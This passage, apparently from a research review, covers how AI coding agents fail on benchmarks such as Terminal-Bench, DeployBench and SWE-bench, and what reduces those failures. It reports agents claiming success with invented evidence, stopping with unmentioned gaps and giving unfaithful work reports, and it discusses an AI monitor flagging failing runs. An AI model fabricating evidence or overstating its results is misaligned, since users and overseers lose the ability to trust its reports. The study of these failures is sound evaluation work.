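Much of the difference probably comes from how the tests work. SCARFBENCH sends requests to a service from outside, whereas the SWE-bench tests call the program's functions directly. If a test passes a new option to a function and the agent never added that option, Python raises a `TypeError`. The study counts this missing feature as a runtime error. The 83% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the repaired programs would crash in use.

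Few of the errors in the final tests had already appeared during the agent's own work. About 1,500 failed attempts had errors in their test logs, but Chen and colleagues found only 51 cases in which the agent had encountered the same error earlier. In most of the failed attempts, the agent had probably not run the code in the way that exposed the fault. Of the 51 repeated errors, ten were `TypeError`, the most common type. Nine were missing modules, but these came from two tasks and affected all eight agents, which suggests a problem with those tasks or their environments.

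## How agents carry an early mistake to the end of a task

Counts of failures by stage show where a problem appeared, but not when the agent made the mistake. To find when it happened, researchers read trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. They have found that many failed runs went wrong within the first few steps, and that the agent often kept working for some time with no visible sign of trouble.

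### Three points in a failed run

The most detailed timing data come from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*. They collected runs by seven models in three agent frameworks (mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Terminus 2) on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. After removing incomplete runs and tasks that some model-framework combinations had not finished, they had 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs across 89 tasks.

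A language model drafted the labels for each failed run. Two people then read the whole record and decided on the final labels, which include three points in time:

- The decisive error is the mistake that, looking back, determined the failure. It need not be the agent's first mistake.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- The first visible evidence is the first output that shows that something is wrong, such as an error message or a failed check.

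Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7 and passed lock-in by about step 12. Of the failed runs that showed visible evidence, half had done so by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

These medians are five steps apart, but when Zhao and colleagues measured the gap within each run, the median was only one step. Agents had no steps in which to correct the mistake in 39% of failed runs, and more than ten in 239 runs (20%).

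In one of their examples, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing git repository. At step 2 it ran this command in the folder `/app`:

```
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

The command searches for a `.git` folder, which marks a repository, and moves to the folder that contains it. It printed nothing, and the agent assumed it was now inside the repository, but it was still in `/app`, outside any repository. The search had probably found nothing, in which case `dirname` returns ".", the current folder, and `cd` stays there without reporting an error.

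Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6, when the agent tried to create a branch and started on the site. Over the next 16 steps, it wrote every page in the wrong folder. At step 23, it ran `git add -A` to record its work and got the message "fatal: not a git repository". This error appeared 21 steps after the mistake, but running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the mistake at step 3.

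Git normally prints the same error when someone tries to create a branch outside a repository, but the published excerpt shows no output at step 6. If the message did appear, the agent had evidence of the problem much earlier and overlooked it.

#### How far to trust the labels

Zhao and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that they saw no recovery, not that recovery was impossible. After step 23, the agent could still have moved its pages into a repository.

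The annotators also knew that the run had failed when they identified the decisive error. They agreed closely on when it occurred (a weighted kappa of at least 0.94), but their agreement doesn't prove that the run would have succeeded without the mistake. To test that, researchers would have to return to that step, correct the mistake and let the agent continue.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* relies less on hindsight because its annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. The study covered 2,518 runs, mostly on command-line tasks. Among the runs with at least one mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% and never noticed the first mistake in 38.5%.

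The counts in *Failure as a Process* imply a similar recovery rate. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs, about 433, had recovered from at least one error. If every failed run also contained an error, about 27% of runs with errors succeeded.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Some of this increase probably comes from one mistake leading to another, but agents also make more mistakes in the difficult parts of a task.

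### Why agents make the decisive error

Zhao and colleagues assigned one cause to each decisive error.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable approach but could not carry it out | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
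| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

The paper calls unchecked assumptions, ignored requirements, misread output, disregarded evidence and premature action "epistemic" errors, because the agent had the information it needed or could have obtained it. Together, these errors account for 57.9% of the failures.

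In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It put `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, in front of its first command and got the error "sudo: not found". This means only that `sudo` is not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

The agent's next command was `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, which produced the same message. The shell runs the part after `&&` only if the first part succeeds, so `mkdir` had worked, and the agent had just created the folder it thought it could not create. It still built the shared folder in the wrong place, under its home directory `/root`, though it set all the access rules correctly. `/root` is the administrator's home directory, so the agent had probably had administrator rights all along.

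It is hard to tell an unchecked assumption from missing knowledge here, because the agent may not have known that containers often run as root and leave out `sudo`. The 57.9% therefore depends on how annotators judged cases like this one, though they agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.83).

#### Differences between models and frameworks

Epistemic errors were the largest group of failures for all 21 combinations of model and framework. Their share ranged from 44% for Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2. Success rates ranged from 19% to 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19% of its tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 40% in Terminus 2, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved between 35% and 40% in all three frameworks.

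Zhao and colleagues do not report the timing separately for each model. All seven models date from 2025, so the medians of 7, 12 and 16 steps may not hold for models available in December 2026. Stronger models may make fewer early mistakes or notice them sooner.

### What agents do after going wrong

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. The table shows what agents mainly did after lock-in, and the third column gives each behaviour's share of all the steps they took from then on.

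| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of steps after lock-in | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem used up the most work. An agent that has misdiagnosed a fault can make many repairs that look sensible but don't help.

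Agents invented evidence in 26% of failed runs, counting runs where another behaviour was the main one. In 84% of these cases they started at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues regard inventing evidence as a response to failure rather than a cause. But the median starting point is the lock-in step itself, and annotators may sometimes have placed lock-in there because the agent had started inventing results and stopped trying to fix the problem.

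Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs did they respond before lock-in, the point at which recovery became impossible. The difference is partly due to the counting method, which included responses from the whole of a successful run but only those before lock-in in a failed run.

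#### Responses to failed commands in DeployBench

DeployBench, the benchmark of published research software, seems to show a similar difference. After a command failed, agents in successful runs more often read the logs or changed the command, while agents in failed runs more often waited or repeated it. Successful runs averaged about 6 failed commands (463 in total), and failed runs averaged about 13 (2,346 in total).

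However, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 1,748 of these 2,809 failed commands and 85% of the cases of waiting or repeating. Many of the failures were not real errors, because Wang and colleagues count a command as failed when it is slow and OpenHands stops waiting for it. An agent can set a longer limit, which GPT-5.3-Codex did for every command and Gemini did for only 2% of its commands.

Gemini also failed 37 of its 51 runs, so its behavior strongly affects the figures for failed runs. The other models responded to only 22% of failed commands by waiting or repeating. The pooled difference between successful and failed runs may therefore be largely a difference between Gemini and the other models. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same model would be a better test.

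The models responded differently to failed commands. GPT-5.3-Codex read logs or files after 72% of its failed commands, while Grok 4.20 stopped or wrote its final report after 36% of its own.

### Predicting failure from part of a run

If the decisive error comes early, another program might catch it while the agent is still working. Zhao and colleagues tested this using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor. It read the beginning of a run, without seeing how the run ended, and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 2,659 partial records from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

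The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it missed most failures. It flagged 18.2% of the partial records that had passed lock-in when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It raised an alarm before lock-in for fewer than 9% of failures, so it mostly detected failures that had already happened.

The requirements helped most with errors that are invisible without them:

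| Cause of the decisive error | Flagged with the task name only | Flagged with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Unchecked assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Limited capability | 12% | 30% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |

Obstacles such as a blocked download produce error messages that anyone can recognise, but a service on port 9080 looks healthy unless the monitor has been given the port that the tests will call, 8080.

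The 82% also depends on the sample, in which half the runs had failed. If an agent rarely fails, a larger share of the monitor's alarms will be false, even though it wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of early records from successful runs.

Finding an agent's first mistake is hard even with the complete record of the run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, had to identify the first mistake in a finished run. The best result was 26.8% on software engineering runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs.

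Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels behind the timing data in *Failure as a Process*. Two people checked the labels and could correct mistakes, but both started from the same draft. Their close agreement may overstate how well two people would agree if they worked from the raw record.

### How agents decide that they have finished

In DeployBench, agents had to finish by reporting the setup's status as success, partial or failed. Of the 181 failed runs, 79 ended because the agent ran out of time or steps, and 102 ended because it chose to stop. In those 102 runs, the agent reported success in 60 and partial success in 32.

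Wang and colleagues count all 92 of these reports as mismatches with the hidden check, which seems too strict for the partial ones. Agents chose to stop with a partial report 33 times, and only one of those machines passed, so a partial report usually meant that the setup did not work.

The reports of success were much less reliable. Agents ended 161 runs themselves, and 59 of those passed. One of the 59 ended with a partial report, so at most 58 of the 118 success reports were correct.

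The two weakest models, GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok 4.20, account for 70 of the 102 times a model stopped too early. The other three models account for only 32, but they reported success every time.

#### A test that was easier than the task

A capable model can be wrong about having finished a task. In the AdaLoRA task described earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex reported success after testing only the method's own small library, `loralib`, on a toy model.

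The paper's experiment also needs software from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and tools for using them. The toy test never used that software, so it could not show that it was missing. Running the paper's own training script for even a few seconds would have shown the agent the error that later stopped the hidden check.

Wang and colleagues call this self-validation drift, meaning that the agent checks something different from, or easier than, what the task requires. All 32 mistaken stops by the three stronger models followed a check that used the actual software in some way. The two weaker models relied on superficial checks, such as importing a library or printing a help message, in 16 of their 70 mistaken stops.

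The instructions probably contributed to the false reports of success. Agents had to run "a simple smoke test" (a quick check that a program works at all), such as a small demo, and the prompt forbade running the full experiments. Running the real script for three training steps would have met this request, but running the toy model arguably met it too. A prompt that named the script to run might have led to fewer false reports.

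#### Completion reports from newer models

Newer models also report success too readily. *Multi-step SWE*, the November 2026 study in which agents handle a series of requests on one program, examined 2,157 final reports. In 52% of the failed requests, the agent said the work was complete and mentioned no gap. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

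An agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence that it succeeded. When agents claimed completion without mentioning any gap, 57% of requests failed, compared with 65% of all requests. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web-page layout program that passed every public test but sized floats (boxes that text flows around) incorrectly. Two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests.

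Agents often leave errors in their work even after checking it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten agents checked their finished work in 99.5% of cases. When a check flagged an error, the error was real about 93% of the time, but the agents repaired only about half of these errors. The checks also missed many other errors.

A successful build can be an inadequate check of an agent's work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task that required dropdown menus for choosing domains. The agent changed one form and the backend. After the build passed, the agent reported "All changes are in place", but separate controls on the same page still used text boxes.

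*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) places the main weakness at the end of the run. It examined 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a later version of the benchmark, that the model Kimi K3 failed in the openJiuwen framework. The agent had mostly kept its intermediate progress but lacked a suitable standard for judging the result. In three cases it noticed a discrepancy, blamed something other than its own work and stopped, and the grader then failed it for that same discrepancy.

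This finding is compatible with early errors being decisive, because a run can contain a mistake at step 7 and also lack the final check that would have caught it. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that newer models fail mainly because of early mistakes.

### Whether length itself causes failure

Every model in DeployBench used more tokens in its failed runs than in its successful ones. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, averaged 2.69 million tokens per failed run and 1.63 million per successful run. This may be because long runs give an agent more chances to go wrong, or because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often.

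In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) used 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents to separate these explanations. Nearly every agent had attempted all 500 bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, so they could compare the same data in two ways.

They first compared each agent's failed runs with its successful ones. The failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. This comparison mixes easy and hard tasks. If an agent needs 20 steps for an easy bug and 60 for a hard one, and fails mainly on the hard ones, its failed runs will be longer even if the extra steps do no harm.

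They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%).

The reversal is good evidence that task difficulty explains much of the usual link between length and failure. It does not show that extra steps help, because agents with better models may tend to take more steps in the second comparison.

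The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to how it worked. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 took 37 and 36 steps on the same bug in the same framework. Claude explored the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it several times. GPT-4 edited the right file repeatedly, caused 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). These correlations don't prove that waiting longer would improve an agent, because the agents that edited before reading mostly ran older models, such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing.

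Careful reading does not prevent every wrong diagnosis either. Twelve bugs needed only a small change to one file, yet none of the 19 agents fixed them. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best attempts and found that the agent had located the right file in all 12 but misjudged where or how broadly to make the repair in 10.

One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution for display. It then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the chart. The correct repair changes three lines to save the original value. The agent instead tried to prevent the doubling on screen and edited four other files. Such repairs ran and passed the agents' own tests, so the agents had no reason to reconsider their diagnosis.

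#### Where runs stall on larger tasks

Tasks that take an expert days might show the effects of length more clearly. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 such tasks, with an average of 104 source files and more than 1,000 minutes of expert work. They divided each task into steps and scored agents on the share they completed.

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code finished less than 30% of the steps in 38% of its runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in OpenHands did so in 65%. Most runs stalled below 30% for only four of the nine models Feng and colleagues tested, although they write that the majority of tasks do. For the other five models, the share was between 38% and 47%.

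A low score also does not necessarily mean the agent made its mistake early. The agent's last edit could stop the program from starting, and most of the tests may then fail. The scores measure how much worked at the end, not when things went wrong, which the labels in *Failure as a Process* record.

Feng and colleagues also read 50 failed trajectories. In many, the agent kept making superficial changes, rerunning the same command and getting the same error until it ran out of steps. In others, it mistook a fault in the environment for a fault in the code and edited the code. Simple syntax errors were rarely the cause of failure. In the same study, plans and guidance from people raised success rates considerably.

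### Mistakes that later work inherits

An early mistake can also do damage when later work builds on it. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) asked agents to write 50 Python projects from a requirements document. They then traced why agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed to meet 1,000 requirements.

Planning errors accounted for 55.8% of the unmet requirements. Agents overlooked 27.9% of all unmet requirements and misunderstood 22.2%, and early design flaws blocked 5.6%. Another 21.0% failed because they depended on another feature that did not work. The researchers suggest that a few faulty features caused many of these failures, but they do not trace each one to its source.

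An experiment in the same study gives more direct evidence that a plan can do harm. In one arrangement, a developer agent wrote the project and a tester agent checked and corrected it. In another, a designer agent first wrote a detailed design for the developer to follow. The table shows the share of requirements each arrangement met.

| Model | Developer and tester | Designer, developer and tester |
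|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 22.6% |

The developer agent still had the original requirements in both arrangements. The researchers think it treated the design as authoritative and copied its errors into the code. This would explain the result, but they did not test it by giving the agent a corrected design. A long design document may also have distracted the agent or used up effort it needed elsewhere.

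#### Upgrades that build on earlier upgrades

*SWE-Chain* (2026) tests how carried-over mistakes affect software maintenance. An agent upgrades a Python package through a series of releases, starting each upgrade from the code it produced for the last one. The benchmark has 12 such chains, with 155 upgrades in total, for packages such as Flask and pytest. Each upgrade starts in a new session, so the agent has its earlier code but no memory of writing it.

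One measure is what share of the tests for the new release's behaviour pass. Another, precision, also counts older tests that the agent broke. If 60 new tests pass and the agent has broken 15 old ones, precision is 60 out of 75, or 80%.

The agent got one chance to fix errors, such as a failed import, that kept the tests from running properly. The table shows the results with and without that chance.

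| Model | New tests passed, without fix | New tests passed, with fix | Precision, without fix | Precision, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.3% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 72.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 38.1% | 31.8% | 49.9% |
| Average of nine combinations | 39.7% | 44.8% | 54.0% | 65.4% |

Precision rose more than the share of new tests passed. One broken import can make hundreds of tests fail, including tests of features the agent never touched. Some of the apparent damage to old features therefore came from a setup mistake that the agent could repair in one attempt.

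The instructions given to the agent at the start of each upgrade mattered even more in one pytest chain. With only a description of each problem, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 62.6% of the new tests, but its precision was 7.8%. When the description also included the expected behaviour and constraints, the model passed 66.1% with 88.1% precision. GPT-5.5's precision jumped in the same way. Precision below 10% suggests one or a few mistakes broke most of the test suite.

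The main results of *SWE-Chain* show that agents do poorly on chains of upgrades. They do not show how much of this is due to inherited mistakes, because they do not include runs that start each upgrade from the maintainers' correct code.

In the benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features in stages and write their own tests. Stages that passed the agent's own tests still failed the hidden tests 28.7% of the time when the previous stage had succeeded, and 75.5% of the time when it had failed. An agent's own tests are therefore less reliable when it is building on faulty code. However, difficult projects could produce the same pattern, because they make failure likely at every stage.

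In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), when an agent repaired such a fault before continuing, the next request failed no more often than one that started from code known to be correct. This suggests that the fault itself causes many of the later failures, although the repaired faults may have been in easier projects.

### Whether the same delay explains startup failures

In the Terminal-Bench runs, evidence of a mistake often appeared long after the agent made it. Many startup failures may also come from much earlier mistakes, because a build does not check most of the settings that a program reads at launch. For example, an agent could write the wrong port number early on, see every build succeed and discover the mistake only when it starts the service.

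This remains an inference, because none of the three sources records both when the agent made the decisive error and whether the task then failed at the build, at startup or in a behavioural test. Zhao and colleagues recorded the timing of the error, while SCARFBENCH and ABC-Bench record where the attempt failed.

Individual cases provide direct evidence of such a delay. In the earlier DataHub example, the agent installed an unsuitable version of Node at command 7, and the failure appeared at command 14. But the agent was still building the web interface at that point, not starting a finished service.

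A mistake in an early build stage can also happen late in the agent's work. For example, an agent may write all the code first and the Dockerfile last. If the Dockerfile's launch command contains a wrong path, the error will appear as soon as the agent starts the container, perhaps one step after the mistake. An agent may also change a dependency in its final edit, after its last successful launch.

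In other runs, the agent never starts the program the way the grading software will, so it sees no evidence of its mistake however long it works. The failure appears only after the agent has stopped, as in the AdaLoRA run. A faster warning during the run would not have helped, because nothing the agent ran could have triggered one.

Researchers could measure how common each pattern is by marking the decisive error in each SCARFBENCH or ABC-Bench trajectory and noting when, if ever, the agent first launched the service. If most decisive errors came early and most launches came late, agents would benefit from starting the service sooner. If many agents never launched it, the instructions or the final check would be the first thing to change.

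## What reduces these failures, and by how much

Several remedies get more programs to build or start, but not all of these gains extend to behavioural tests. One agent got almost nine times as many services to start when it had written migration guides, but most of those services still failed most of their tests. Some of the largest gains on tests came from giving the agent a human plan or showing it which tests had failed. Each experiment used its own tasks, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable across remedies.

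### Migration guides for Java frameworks

The SCARFBENCH guides come in six folders, one for each direction of migration. Each folder has a main file that sets out the order of work and three reference files that cover dependencies, configuration and code. The reference files show what replaces each part of the old framework in the new one.

Pavuluri and colleagues describe such replacements in their account of the stock-trading application's Spring and Quarkus versions. The Quarkus version uses `quarkus-hibernate-orm` instead of the Spring library `spring-boot-starter-data-jpa`, and its database settings have names that begin with `quarkus.datasource`. Some changes also require differently structured code, such as replacing Spring's message queues with "reactive channels" in Quarkus.

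The table shows each agent's results without and with the guides.

| Agent | Small apps started | Tests passed, small apps | Whole apps started | Tests passed, whole apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 7% → 61% | 2% → 15% | 13% → 7% | 2% → 0% |
| Codex | 10% → 52% | 3% → 14% | 17% → 10% | 2% → 2% |
| OpenCode | 10% → 52% | 6% → 14% | 0% → 7% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen CLI | 13% → 36% | 5% → 11% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 3% |
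| Claude Code | 24% → 28% | 12% → 7% | 30% → 40% | 5% → 12% |

On small applications, the guides helped mainly by getting more services to start, so that they could be tested. Dividing the test pass rate by the startup rate suggests that Gemini CLI's running services passed roughly a quarter of their tests with or without guides. For Claude Code, the share fell from about half without guides to a quarter with them. Some of that drop may have come from harder applications that started only with the guides.

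Claude Code's losses came mostly from applications it moved away from Jakarta EE. When it moved small applications from Jakarta EE to Spring, guides raised its startup rate from 24% to 52%, but the share of tests passed fell from 12% to 2%. When Codex moved applications from Quarkus to Spring, its share of tests passed rose from 4% to 39% with guides.

Some of Claude Code's losses may have occurred because the sample guide lacked a launch step, which the longer prompt included. Pavuluri and colleagues present the experiment as a comparison of two ways to organise a prompt, but they did not test guides with a launch step, so the value of the reference files alone is unknown.

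The results for whole applications are too sparse to show a clear effect. Gemini CLI's drop from 13% to 7% means it started two applications instead of four.

Guides also reduced the estimated charges for model use from $3,478 to $1,481 across the five agents, or from about $3.41 to $1.45 per attempt. Part of the saving probably came from skipping the launch and tests. The figures exclude the cost of writing the guides.

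### A procedure for dependency upgrades

Luo and colleagues wrote DepUpgrader, a short set of instructions, after studying why agents failed in DepBench. It tells the agent to work in this order:

1. Put the requested version in the manifest and lock file, or confirm that it is there.
2. Read the documentation or installed code for that exact version. Write down each old function, its replacement, the required edit and the evidence for it, without guessing.
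3. Search the project for every use of the old functions, including uses through wrappers.
4. Change the affected code consistently and leave compatible code alone.
5. After the last edit, check the installed version, run the relevant builds and tests, and search again for old uses.

The guide therefore mostly affects the code changes that follow a successful installation. With GPT-5.5, Copilot CLI went from completing 100 of the 203 tasks to 115 (49.3% to 56.7%), and Codex went from 99 to 105 (48.8% to 51.7%). Luo and colleagues report these as relative gains of 15.0% and 6.1%, which correspond to 7.4 and 3.0 percentage points. Both gains hold in the hidden tests.

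Copilot CLI may have gained more because it rarely took the second step on its own. Without the guide, it consulted documentation about the dependency in only 18 of its 203 runs, compared with 97 for Codex. But the two solved almost the same number of tasks without the guide, so reading more documentation can't have been a large advantage by itself.

Codex's six extra tasks could easily be chance variation between runs. Copilot CLI's 15 are more convincing, but Luo and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and explain how they combined the runs only in separate documentation. They tested the guide on the same tasks whose failures inspired it, so the gain may be smaller on new upgrades. They do not report what the guide cost to run or which of its steps mattered.

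### A memory of past setup failures

Most setup agents start each project with no record of what worked on earlier ones. SetupX, an agent by Zhou and colleagues, keeps a database of past problems and fixes.

A language model builds the database from records of earlier setups, each labeled a success or a failure. It matches each problem with the later action that solved it and saves the pair as an entry. One entry covers conflicts in projects that use Poetry, a Python package manager. It lists error text to look for ("version solving failed"), advises against bypassing Poetry with pip, and gives the commands to run instead. It also shows that the system had suggested the entry 63 times, with 37 successes and 15 failures.

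When SetupX hits an error, it searches the database for similar situations and ranks the entries by this score:

similarity × (1 + success rate) × weight

Entries with at least five uses get a weight of 1.5 if their success rate is 20% or more and 0.6 if it is below 10%. All other entries get a weight of 1. The Poetry entry succeeded in 59% of its uses, so its similarity is multiplied by about 2.4, and it can outrank a new entry that matches the error much more closely. A language model then picks up to three of the top ten entries.

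Before trying a fix, SetupX saves a snapshot of the container. It adapts the advice to the project, runs the commands and restores the snapshot if they fail. It can also go back several snapshots, which helps when an early choice doesn't cause an error until later, as with the unsuitable Node version in DataHub. Before finishing, the agent calls a separate checker that runs the project's tests but is not allowed to change the setup.

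#### What the memory added

In the final grading, one language model looks for faults by importing the main dependencies, trying commands from the README and running the tests. A second model checks each alleged fault by running one or two commands of its own, and the setup fails if even one fault is confirmed.

Without the memory, SetupX's score on the 100 Python repositories fell from 92% to 82%, still nine points above Claude Code's. The remaining lead must come from other parts of the system, but Zhou and colleagues do not separate the effect of snapshots from that of the checker.

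The memory helped only when the advice was well chosen:

| Memory | How SetupX chose the advice | Repositories set up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82 |
| Clean | A model picked from the top ten | 92 |
| Clean | The top three search results | 86 |
| With irrelevant entries added | A model picked from the top ten | 88 |
| With irrelevant entries added | The top three search results | 81 |

The memory did not help when it contained irrelevant entries and no model filtered them out. Neighbouring rows differ by only a few repositories, and each setting had one run.

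Zhou and colleagues report that the running cost was about the same with and without the memory. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the cost more than tenfold, but the result stayed at 92. These costs presumably exclude building the database.

The memory entries came from the same collection of Python repositories as the 100 test projects, although Zhou and colleagues removed entries from the test projects themselves. The memory might help less with projects from elsewhere or in other languages. The experiment also covers only existing code, so it does not show whether a better setup leads to better code changes.

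The checks do not rule out dishonest setups either, such as the fake packages in Matter's experiments.

### Fixed stages and a judge that examines the evidence

In AnalysisAgent, the agent that Bouzenia and colleagues built to install and run software analysis tools, the framework divides the work into four stages:

1. The agent writes a Dockerfile. It can only read and write files until the container is running and answers a command.
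2. It installs the analysis tool and tries it on something small.
3. It builds the project and prepares the files that the tool needs.
4. It runs the tool on the project itself.

The framework enforces the move to the second stage, but the agent decides when the second and third stages are complete. When the agent declares the whole task finished, a judge checks the evidence.

The judge is a separate call to the same language model. It receives a summary of the commands, recent output and the locations of the result files, but not the agent's reasoning. It checks that the tool ran on the requested project and compares the output with an example based on the tool's documentation. If it rejects the result, the agent gets the reason and continues working.

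Bouzenia and colleagues measured each part's effect by removing one part at a time and running all 35 tasks once with DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Version | Tasks completed, checked by a person | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 89% | $0.34 | $0.38 |
| Judge replaced by Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | $0.36 | $0.45 |
| No judge | 69% | $0.31 | $0.45 |
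| No stages | 60% | $0.45 | $0.75 |
| Full logs instead of shortened ones | 51% | $0.37 | $0.72 |

Adding the judge raised the cost by three cents per task and the number of completed tasks by seven. Without stages, the agent completed fewer tasks and cost more, partly because it needed more steps. Using a different model as the judge worked less well than using the agent's own model, but the difference was only three tasks in a single run.

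These are gains in final results, because a task counts as a success only if the tool produced a real analysis of the project. Bouzenia and colleagues confirmed this by rebuilding the agents' setups and inspecting the output. They later ran some of the setups for three hours each and found two previously unknown bugs: a crash in the network scanner masscan and a calculation error in the program-analysis toolkit radare2.

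AnalysisAgent completed an average of 79% of the tasks across four models, compared with 57% for ExecutionAgent, the next best agent. It also made fewer false claims of success. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it claimed to have finished 94% of the tasks and had completed 91%, while mini-SWE-agent claimed to have finished all of them but had completed 57%.

A weak model makes a weak judge, however. With GPT-5-nano, AnalysisAgent claimed 77% and had completed 54%.

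### Test feedback, plans and human guidance

On LongCLI-Bench's 20 large programming tasks, Feng and colleagues compared three kinds of help. In self-correction, the agent saw the test results and tried again, for up to three rounds in total. In the second setting, it received a human plan without code before it started. In the third, it could ask a person for guidance up to three times, and the person explained the next steps but refused to write code.

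The table shows the share of tasks that passed every test, including tests of older features, and the average time.

| Help given | Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | Time | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 9 min | 16.7% | 18 min |
| Test feedback | 40.0% | 27 min | 55.0% | 44 min |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 11 min | 58.3% | 15 min |
| Human guidance | 45.0% | 26 min | 58.3% | 40 min |
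| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22 min | 61.7% | 35 min |

Feng and colleagues' experiment does not show a difference in success between self-correction and working with people. Self-correction with test feedback added 25 and 38 percentage points, and a human plan was only 2 to 3 points better, which is less than the 5 points that one of the 20 tasks is worth. Their abstract nevertheless calls the gains from self-correction marginal and those from working with people significantly higher.

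The plan saved a lot of running time, but someone had to write it, and Feng and colleagues do not report how long that took. Even a rough plan may require considerable work for tasks of this size.

The agent given test feedback saw results from the same tests that decided its score. A user can provide such feedback only if someone has already written thorough tests. If the agent writes its own tests, it may repeat its misunderstanding of the task in them.

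More rounds of feedback can also damage features that already worked. Between the second and third rounds, the share of tasks in which all older features stayed intact fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Each change is about one task, so neither is strong evidence of a trend.

### Changing the framework or training the model

Changing the agent framework can matter as much as any of these remedies. GPT-5's score on ABC-Bench fell by about 30 percentage points when Yang and colleagues moved it from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 also did best in OpenHands.

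The DepBench results showed that a framework's effect depends on the model, so this is not a reason to use OpenHands everywhere. It is worth comparing frameworks on one's own tasks before paying for a stronger model.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on a public collection of records of agents doing programming work. The share of tasks solved rose from 8.3% to 13.9% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 8.9% to 33.8%, or about 56 more of the 224 tasks.

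ABC-Bench counts a task as solved only if it passes its functional tests, so these gains hold through the final stage. But Yang and colleagues don't show whether the trained models wrote better Dockerfiles, better code or both, and they don't report the cost of training. The trained Qwen3-32B still did worse than GPT-5, so the experiment shows how much training can help a weak model catch up, but not what it would add to a strong one.

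### Checks closer to real use

Many of these failures went unnoticed because the agent's last check was easier than the real task. Three checks would come closer to real use, but researchers have measured some much more thoroughly than others.

#### Building on a clean machine

A clean build exposes undeclared packages. Yang et al. and Bouzenia et al. rebuild the agents' work only to grade it, so their experiments do not show how much agents would improve if they ran a clean build themselves, as HerAgent does.

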